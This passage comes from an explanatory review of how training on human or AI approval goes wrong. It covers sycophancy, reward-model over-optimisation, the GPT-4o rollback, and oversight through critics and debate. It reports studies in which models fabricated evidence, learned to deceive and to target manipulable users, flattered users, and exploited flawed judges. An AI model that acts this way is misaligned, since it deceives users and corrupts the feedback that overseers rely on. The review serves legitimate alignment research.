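People who rely on the re-run model's answers are therefore probably better off, but the re-run doesn't show whether the remaining errors are easier or harder to spot. They could be harder, because once a program marks invented quotations, a wrong answer has to rely more on real quotations taken out of context, which a hurried reader may find harder to reject.

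### Later experiments

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with human judges. Several groups have tested the same mechanism with AI judges, which are cheap enough to query at every stage of training.

Google DeepMind's version avoids the critics' main objection, because both the model and its judge see the whole problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy rose from a little under 66 per cent to a peak of about 73, then fell while the reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Training against an answer key reached 77 per cent. A judge with exploitable mistakes is therefore enough to cause over-optimisation, even when it sees the whole problem, though in this experiment accuracy improved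 first. Developers without an answer key would have trouble knowing when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a second player that criticises each solution.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports the closest match to Wen's figures. It trained a model using the lowest score from three AI judges as the reward, a rule that should be hard to exploit. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted still rose from 41.2 to 73.3 per cent, while true accuracy didn't change. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which wasn't used in training, rose from 56 to 85 per cent. The persuasiveness carried over to a new judge, much as it had from Wen's reward models to people.

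The same researchers found that when a judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's, it accepted only 1.2 per cent of wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems. The judge could already solve the problems, but seeing a finished solution first had led it to accept wrong answers. This remedy won't help on tasks that the judge can't do, which are the ones that worry the pessimists most.

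Some of the accepted errors are obvious. In an example from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a small model solving a problem about children's drawings adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. A larger judge model accepted the answer. Most people would catch that mistake, so results from AI judges should be applied to human judges with caution. The researchers also ran a control like Wen's, in which they rewarded true correctness instead of the judge's approval. This raised the accuracy of the larger of their two policies by about five points, whereas the judge's reward left it about the same. Neither reward clearly improved the smaller policy, so its failure to improve can't be blamed on the judge.

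Models also invented evidence in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), where they earned reward purely for changing a listener's belief. When the listener was stubborn, the number of fabricated claims in a game based on Old Bailey trials rose from about one to more than six after 100 training steps. This reward is cruder than approval, since it doesn't depend on whether the listener thinks the argument is good, and the listeners appear to have been simulated. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), evaluators gave top marks to more than 80 per cent of the responses from a model fine-tuned with RLHF, but in a marketplace test the model also made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements.

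*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested how persuasive AI assistants were when assigned an answer to defend, sometimes a false one. The assistants persuaded people of false answers, and the study found no sign that they were more persuasive when defending true ones. But it didn't compare a model before and after training on approval, so it doesn't show whether that training makes wrong answers more convincing.

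A direct replication would give the policy and the reward model the complete text, train until accuracy improved, and then have people judge the policy's wrong answers to the same questions before and after training. Chandna and colleagues have already built the training part of that experiment, and Wen and colleagues have built the judging part.

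## What graders prefer, and what happens as training on it continues

Graders prefer answers that agree with them and trust answers that sound sure. Both tendencies are well documented, and both can work against correct reasoning.

### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five AI assistants for sycophancy. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

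To test whether human preferences encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then used a statistical model to predict from these features which answer people had chosen. It was right for 71.3 per cent of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, and being more truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

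Training magnifies small preferences, even one of six points. Suppose people choose the agreeable answer 56 times in 100 when everything else is equal. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives that answer a reward advantage of log(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. At β = 0.1, fully successful training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2.4), or about 11. A model that endorsed a user's false belief 10 per cent of the time before training would do so 55 per cent of the time afterwards.

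Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. The increase depends on the reward gap and also on p(1 − p), where p is the share of agreeable answers before training, so it is small if the model almost never gives in at the start. In the example above, a starting share of 0.1 per cent would rise to about 1 per cent, but at β = 0.05 it would reach 11 per cent. A model's initial confidence in the facts therefore protects it less as training gets stronger.

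Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. This comparison favoured the persuasive answer, which the researchers had selected from 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but the persuasive answer still won 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

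Optimizing for this reward model had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using the reward model to pick the best of several answers reduced others. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so human comparisons can't be its only source.

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model grade 41,783 examples from three preference datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. The figures below are the percentage of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

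| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In two of the datasets, people favoured agreement more when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, while Chatbot Arena's voters did the opposite. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the difference may not be due entirely to who judged them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the choices but did not train a model on them.

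They also tested 14 models, the newest from early 2026, on 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent, with some Claude models close to zero. Developers probably used human preferences somewhere in training all these models, so the wide range suggests that sycophancy depends heavily on how those preferences are used. On average, models agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14 per cent from users who seemed open to it. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the overall rate by 7 percentage points. The users were synthetic, so these figures don't show how often models agree inappropriately with real people.

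Replacing human judges with AI ones doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness. Its rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model on 20 such rubrics, using a separate run for each. The trained models agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on rubrics that rewarded the opposite values. The effect was modest even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the direction of the effect varied.

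### Answers that sound sure

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. The researchers instructed language models to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or gave no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked the errors in each answer and were asked to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers then checked a sample themselves.

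| Tone | Answers in which crowdworkers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the authoritative ones. Hosking and colleagues found the opposite when they labelled the answers themselves, though they concede that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for errors but doesn't explain why crowdworkers reported more of them.

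General impressions seem to affect how people judge facts. When researchers paired a question with an answer to a different question, crowdworkers rightly marked the answer as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though its facts had not changed.

Quality ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), so training on those ratings could make models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality. This is only weak evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models differed in many other ways.

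Recent reward models still favour confident answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top-ranked model on a prominent benchmark. They added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers and measured how often each model still scored the correct answer above a wrong one. This accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average. When both answers were wrong, every model tended to score the one stated without doubt higher.

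The researchers reduced this bias by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging, then removing that direction. The same method worked for length bias but did not work well for sycophancy. Developers can also overcorrect. Several newer reward models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for long answers, had become biased against them and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that fixing one bias at a time can redirect the pressure of training towards another.

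### Why quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how over-optimisation develops as training continues. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human graders. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, trained policies against the smaller models, and scored the policies' outputs with the gold model.

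The gold score followed this formula:

R(d) = d · (α − β_RL · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, which measures how far training has moved the model. The researchers fitted α and β_RL to the data, and β_RL is different from the β that weights the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Roughly, α measures how quickly quality improves at first, and β_RL measures how strongly the reward model's flaws reduce it as training continues. The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = exp(α/β_RL − 1).

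With invented values of α = 1 and β_RL = 0.4, and a trained reward model whose own score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d, the result looks like this:

| Distance d | KL divergence | Score in training | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 5.4 | 1.8 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 9.6 | 1.3 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 14.6 | 0 |
| 16 | 256 | 19.2 | −1.7 |

Quality falls back to its starting level by d = 12.2, and beyond that the model is worse than it was before training, even though its score is still rising.

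Shapira and colleagues' theory shows that rare answers with very high scores can cause such a reversal. Suppose a model corrects a user's mistake half the time and agrees with it half the time. Every correction scores 1. Most agreeing answers score 0, but one in a hundred is charming enough to score 3. With light training (β = 1), agreement falls from 50 to 30 per cent because corrections score better on average, so the reward model looks safe. With heavier training (β = 0.3), agreement rises to 89 per cent because the charming answers have become the most common.

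Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. The penalty for moving away from the starting model worked much like stopping early, and didn't improve the quality available at a given distance from that model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, found that the same curve also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods.

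A developer can't use these curves to predict when to stop training a new model. The original experiments used models from the GPT-3 series, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they produced no explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. But the general pattern recurred in Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment with an AI judge, where accuracy in mathematics peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising.

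### What fresh feedback repairs

Developers can collect new comparisons on the latest model's outputs and train a new reward model before the old one becomes misleading. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, the formula gives a total improvement of

d · (α − β_RL · log d + β_RL · log k)

In the invented example, moving a distance of 8 in one round improves quality by 1.3. Four rounds of 2 improve it by 5.8, because each round stops before its reward model does much harm. Gao and colleagues derived this result by assuming that distances add up and that every round works as well as the first. They expected it to fail if developers divided the distance into too many rounds.

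*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a later simulation study, found more limited gains. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, though it made optimisation less flexible.

In each study, one model both supplied the fresh judgements and served as the standard of truth, so neither study tested what happens when the graders are wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Crowdworkers who put too much trust in answers that sound authoritative might make that mistake more often in later rounds, because the model will have learned to sound authoritative by then.

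### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

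OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. It says OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

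Changing the weights of the reward signals can reverse which behaviour training rewards. Suppose the primary signal scores correcting the user 1 point higher than agreeing, while the users' signal scores agreeing 1.5 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 80 per cent and the users' signal 20 per cent, correcting scores 0.5 points higher overall. If the weights are 55 and 45 per cent, agreeing scores about 0.1 points higher.

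OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The update did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But it judged their response by signals such as thumbs ratings and preferences between answers, which reflect the same kind of approval that the model had been trained to win. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later said this was the wrong decision.

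Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block releases over problems such as deception or hallucination (stating false things as fact), even when user trials went well. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to give more to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account compares versions of the model trained with and without the thumbs ratings, so how much the ratings contributed to the problem is unknown. OpenAI also considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

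### Users and annotators as judges

A user who asks whether an angry message to a colleague is justified has a personal stake in the answer, while a paid annotator who reads the same exchange doesn't, and usually has a second answer to compare. The user also tends to rate the reply before acting on it, and a thumbs-up stays in the data even if the advice later turns out badly.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a difference between users and crowdworkers that fits this account. Chatbot Arena's users favored agreeable answers by 7.8 points when little was at stake and by 16.3 when a lot was. Among Anthropic's crowdworkers, the margin shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9. The crowdworkers were only playing the user, so they may have found it easier to take high-stakes questions seriously, though differences in the questions could also explain the result.

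Training on users' ratings can also teach a model to treat some users differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users in everyday settings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

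Even a small group of vulnerable users can matter, because the solution to the training objective is calculated separately for each prompt, and a prompt can reveal what kind of person wrote it. Suppose manipulation raises approval from 60 to 95 per cent among the vulnerable 2 per cent of users but would repel the rest. A model that manipulates only the vulnerable raises its overall approval by 0.7 points, which a developer might easily overlook. But its approval among those users rises by 35 points, so training reinforces the behaviour in conversations with them. Developers who tested the model only on typical users would not see the manipulation.

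The main objection is that the users were simulated. Real people don't divide neatly into vulnerable and invulnerable groups, and they may give fewer clues about which group they belong to. A model may also be slow to learn a strategy that succeeds in only a few conversations. The experiment shows that the incentive can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial products.

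### Guessing and indifference to truth

A sycophantic model adjusts its answers to the user's beliefs. A model can also become careless about whether what it says is true. *Machine Bullshit* borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to their truth. The paper introduces an index of this indifference and a test with 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of AI assistant. It reports that RLHF made the problem significantly worse, and that asking models to reason step by step before answering increased empty rhetoric and statements that were true but misleading.

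An index of indifference to truth needs an estimate of what a model takes to be true, and researchers have no agreed way to make one. A model that sounds indifferent might instead be confused. The results also date from mid-2025, before the improvements in behaviour that Leike describes.

Scoring rules can encourage false statements even when nobody is fooled. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam that gives no credit for a blank. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, which is more than admitting uncertainty earns. They propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks, because developers build models to do well on them.

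One way to discourage guessing is to subtract c points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50 per cent for a penalty of 1 and 75 per cent for a penalty of 3. This works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right reasonably well, and a large penalty could make it decline to answer too often to be useful.

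Scoring explains only part of why models produce falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that models that predict text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions, before any human feedback. Kalai and colleagues also trace hallucinations to this first stage of training, and say they persist because of scoring.

Human graders may resist the change too. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's quality rating much more than a factual error did. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes a similar problem with WildBench, a benchmark of real users' questions. WildBench gives partial credit for uncertainty, but its rubric still suggests a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with minor fabrications.

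Mechanical checks create the same incentive to guess if they give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, as DeepSeek's did for R1-Zero. Developers using such checks could penalise every wrong answer, because the program identifies them. Human graders could penalise only the errors they noticed, so a guess that sounded convincing enough would still be rewarded.

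## Can people catch wrong reasoning, alone or with AI help?

Human feedback can discourage an error only if graders notice it. When graders can't find errors alone, an AI system might help by pointing out flaws or arguing against another AI. Researchers call this scalable oversight, because the help should improve along with the models people judge.

### Making the check smaller

The case for AI help is that people can often confirm a mistake they would not have found on their own, such as the double-counted drivers in the argument for a new bridge.

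*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example from programming. The task was to write a function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checked whether a file's full path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT, a critic model that OpenAI had trained, wrote that users could get round the check by giving another folder a similar name. Even a reviewer who didn't know about this kind of mistake can test the criticism with one example, "/safedir-old/passwords.txt", which starts with "/safedir" but is in a different folder.

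A critic can also be wrong, and a reviewer who couldn't find the real mistakes may not recognise an invented one. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, deals with this by having two AIs defend opposing answers, each trying to convince a human judge.

Suppose two AIs disagree about the bridge. The first argues that it would take 9,000 cars a day off the old road, 6,000 driven by commuters and 3,000 by people from the eastern suburbs. The second replies that the people from the suburbs are commuters too, so the true figure is 6,000. When the first insists that the groups are separate, the second quotes a note in the town's traffic survey that counts 3,000 people from the eastern suburbs among the 6,000 commuters. The judge only has to read the note to settle the dispute. If the note had listed the groups separately, the first AI would have quoted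 it and the objection would have failed.

Debate therefore favours the truth as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. Debate also depends on evidence the judge can trust, such as the survey. If each AI could invent its own survey, the judge would have to go by whichever sounded better.

### Early experiments with critics and debates

To train and test CriticGPT, OpenAI had contractors add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors then ranked critiques of the code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT with ordinary RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could easily tell whether a critique had found them. On unaltered code they agreed less about which critique was better, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse in automated tests. So even the critic's training relied heavily on gold labels, in this case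 the contractors' descriptions of the bugs they had added.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs added to code than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases the critique led to a substantially lower rating. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6 per cent of the time. This comparison probably overstates how much the critic helped, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

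CriticGPT also invented bugs. Contractors who used it wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone. Compared with CriticGPT alone, they reported fewer false bugs, but their critiques were no more complete. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether training on assisted judgements produces a model that writes better code. They warn that critic models may introduce consistent biases of their own, the kind of error that training magnifies.

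The early debate experiments used questions about science-fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people played all the roles, and many of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Each debater defended one of two answers and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran similar tests with AI debaters and both human and AI judges.

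| Experiment | Judge alone | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael: human debaters, human judges | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael: GPT-4 debaters, human judges | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan: AI debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan: AI debaters, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When judges with a single human adviser reached the wrong verdict, 52 per cent of the cases involved a dishonest adviser from whom the judge had failed to get the key evidence. In a debate, an opponent could have quoted that evidence. GPT-4 made little difference as a debater in 2023 because it argued poorly and kept repeating quotations. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, so it misled fewer judges than people did when acting as a single adviser.

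Michael and colleagues also scored how sure the judges were:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability that the judge finally assigned to the right answer, and t is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. A judge who assigned the right answer 90 per cent lost 0.15 points, compared with 1 point at 50 per cent and 3.3 points at 10 per cent. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89. Judges with a single human adviser averaged −1.24, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by saying 50 per cent at the start and stopping there.

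Khan and colleagues then made their models more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges became less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when both debaters were, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Training on approval also selects for persuasion, so this result suggests that adding an opponent could make such training favour the truth somewhat more. But the researchers only selected and revised arguments and did not train the debaters on the judges' verdicts.

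In both experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked and could prove that a quotation was real. A grader of a difficult proof has the whole text but may not be able to follow it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included this gap in ability in tests on nine tasks, among them mathematics, coding and logic. The judges were AI models, mostly weaker than the debaters. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task. They also did better with debate than alone when they lacked a relevant article, but on the other tasks debate had little or no advantage over answering alone.

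Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, because an adviser who must defend the wrong answer half the time is easy to outperform. The judge was equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. In Google DeepMind's later experiment with an AI judge, adding an opponent also reduced reward hacking during training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to a judge hearing a single adviser.

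### When help hides the AI's mistakes

People and AI could correct each other if they made different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 416 people, who made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The items asked, for example, whether an assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. The researchers chose tasks that were difficult for models, so the error rates don't apply to AI in general.

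Three people judged each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the group's. The table compares these groups with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The groups were right on 62.5 per cent of the items and the AI on 65.3 per cent. Always choosing whichever was right would give 78.0 per cent, so both were wrong on the other 22.0 per cent. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 13 per cent (0.375 × 0.347), so people and AI shared many mistakes but far from all of them.

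Some other raters saw up to three answers suggested by Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each, but not which one Sonnet favoured. For the rest, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about, which the rater could change.

| Change in the groups' accuracy | All items | Items the AI got wrong | Items the AI got right |
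|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers (Sonnet) | −0.8 points | −16.1 points | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | +2.0 points | −14.4 points | +11.5 points |

With Sonnet's suggestions, people's accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. Their overall accuracy fell by only about 0.8 percentage points, because their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the items Sonnet got right, which made up 65.3 per cent of the total.

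AI help could affect a training signal much more than it changes accuracy. Shi and colleagues didn't train a model on these judgements, but a rough estimate is possible if every item is treated as a yes-or-no question, so that a person who answers wrongly when the AI is wrong is agreeing with it. On that assumption, unassisted groups agreed with Sonnet about 76 per cent of the time when it was right and 63 per cent when it was wrong, a gap of 13 points. With Sonnet's suggestions, they agreed about 84 and 79 per cent of the time, a gap of 4 points. If agreement were the reward, training at β = 0.2 would multiply the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by about 1.9 without help but only 1.2 with it. Gemini's help reduced the gap less, from about 14 to 11 points. These figures are approximate because many of the items had more than two possible answers.

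Shi and colleagues stress that they can't say the help caused these differences. They collected the assisted and unassisted judgements in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people to the conditions at random. They also counted an item as one "the AI got wrong" if the model answered it incorrectly when working alone, but that answer could differ from the advice raters saw. On two of the datasets, the model could search the web when working alone but not when helping people.

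Individual cases suggest that people deferred to the advice. In one conversation, an assistant assumed a user was male when giving a statistic about eating disorders, then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters recognised the deception. Sonnet suggested both answers to the assisted raters, with a reason for each, and two of the three chose "not deceptive". Across the deception dataset, when Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time.

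The AI's help could also mislead people when its own answer was right. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was related in a certain way to the birth years of two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the raters saw only its smaller questions, some with answers filled in. Each rater started from a different one of these answers and arrived at a different wrong director.

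Both kinds of help improved accuracy by more than 30 points on a small set of questions about bias and fairness. But people judging detailed plans for a household robot recognised fewer of the unsafe plans with help. They recognised 89.7 per cent without help, 81.2 per cent with suggested answers and 84.9 per cent with smaller questions.

### Confident reviewers and silent defects

People can also miss an AI's mistakes even when they have plenty of opportunity to test its work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests because of an error in two, and had a defect that the tests didn't catch in the other two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

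Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to calculate a customer's bill from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. Testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would, because the balance should be zero and the faulty code would leave $50.

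Dissanayake and colleagues recorded how far participants got with each silent defect:

| What participants did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Worked on a task with a silent defect | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The most common failure was checking something but nothing relevant. A critic could help most here, for example by suggesting a test with a refund. It would help less in the five cases where people had the evidence but didn't see what it meant.

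After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They didn't check more often, but more of their checks were relevant and they interpreted the results better. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so this is weak evidence.

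The researchers planted the defects, and success ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so the 39 per cent isn't a general rate of error detection. But the high confidence is a problem for feedback, because a developer can't rely on graders to identify which of their approvals need rechecking.

### What would make the help more useful

Help is more likely to be useful when the helper and the person make different errors. In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet's errors were more closely correlated with Gemini's (0.60) than with those of unassisted people (0.41). People corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was more accurate overall. A less accurate grader can therefore be more useful, but much of that benefit disappears if the grader sees the AI's answer first and adopts it.

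Developers could ask for a person's judgement before showing any advice. Committing to an answer first helped AI judges, at least on problems they could solve. Developers could also show evidence without a verdict. Shi's team cites a 2026 fact-checking study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results but not its conclusion.

Even if people judge independently of the AI, someone still has to decide whom to believe when they disagree. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even the best selection rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse on average than always using whichever source, people or AI, was better overall. The gain to 78 per cent therefore remains theoretical. Confidence was a poor guide partly because the AI could give the same wrong answer every time it was asked. On unsafe tasks for the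 household robot, for instance, Sonnet's unanimous wrong answers overrode 39 correct human ones.

The helper's incentives also matter. OpenAI rewarded CriticGPT for finding bugs that contractors had planted, and a debater wins by exposing an opponent's mistakes. Neither kind of help in Shi's study came with such an incentive, because the same model proposed the answers and explained them. The study is therefore evidence against showing people an AI's suggestions, but not against critics or debate. The debate experiments are strongest where verified quotations can settle the argument.

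More time helps if people spend it on the right check. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it. In a third of the mistaken verdicts in human debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could respond. But in Shi's study, taking much more time didn't consistently make people more accurate.

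Expertise can help people choose the right check. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. But DeepSeek's experts were slow to find subtle errors in difficult proofs, and the two NeurIPS committees often disagreed about the same paper.

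Experts also share assumptions, and an opponent can challenge these only with evidence the judge will accept. If two AIs had debated the luminiferous aether in front of leading physicists in 1880, the AI arguing against the aether could have pointed out that nobody had detected it, but couldn't have cited the Michelson-Morley experiment, which took place in 1887.

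## Does reasoning learned on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones?

Some tasks will stay too hard for people to check even with AI help, so developers need to know how a model trained on checkable tasks will behave on them. But more than one rule can produce the same answers in training. Suppose people train a model on shop problems they can mark correctly, such as the price of a £50 coat after a 20 per cent discount. The model might learn to give the right answer or the answer that graders will approve, and both rules produce £40. If graders believe that a 20 per cent rise followed by a 20 per cent fall leaves a price unchanged, a model that learned the second rule will answer "unchanged", although the price ends up 4 per cent lower.

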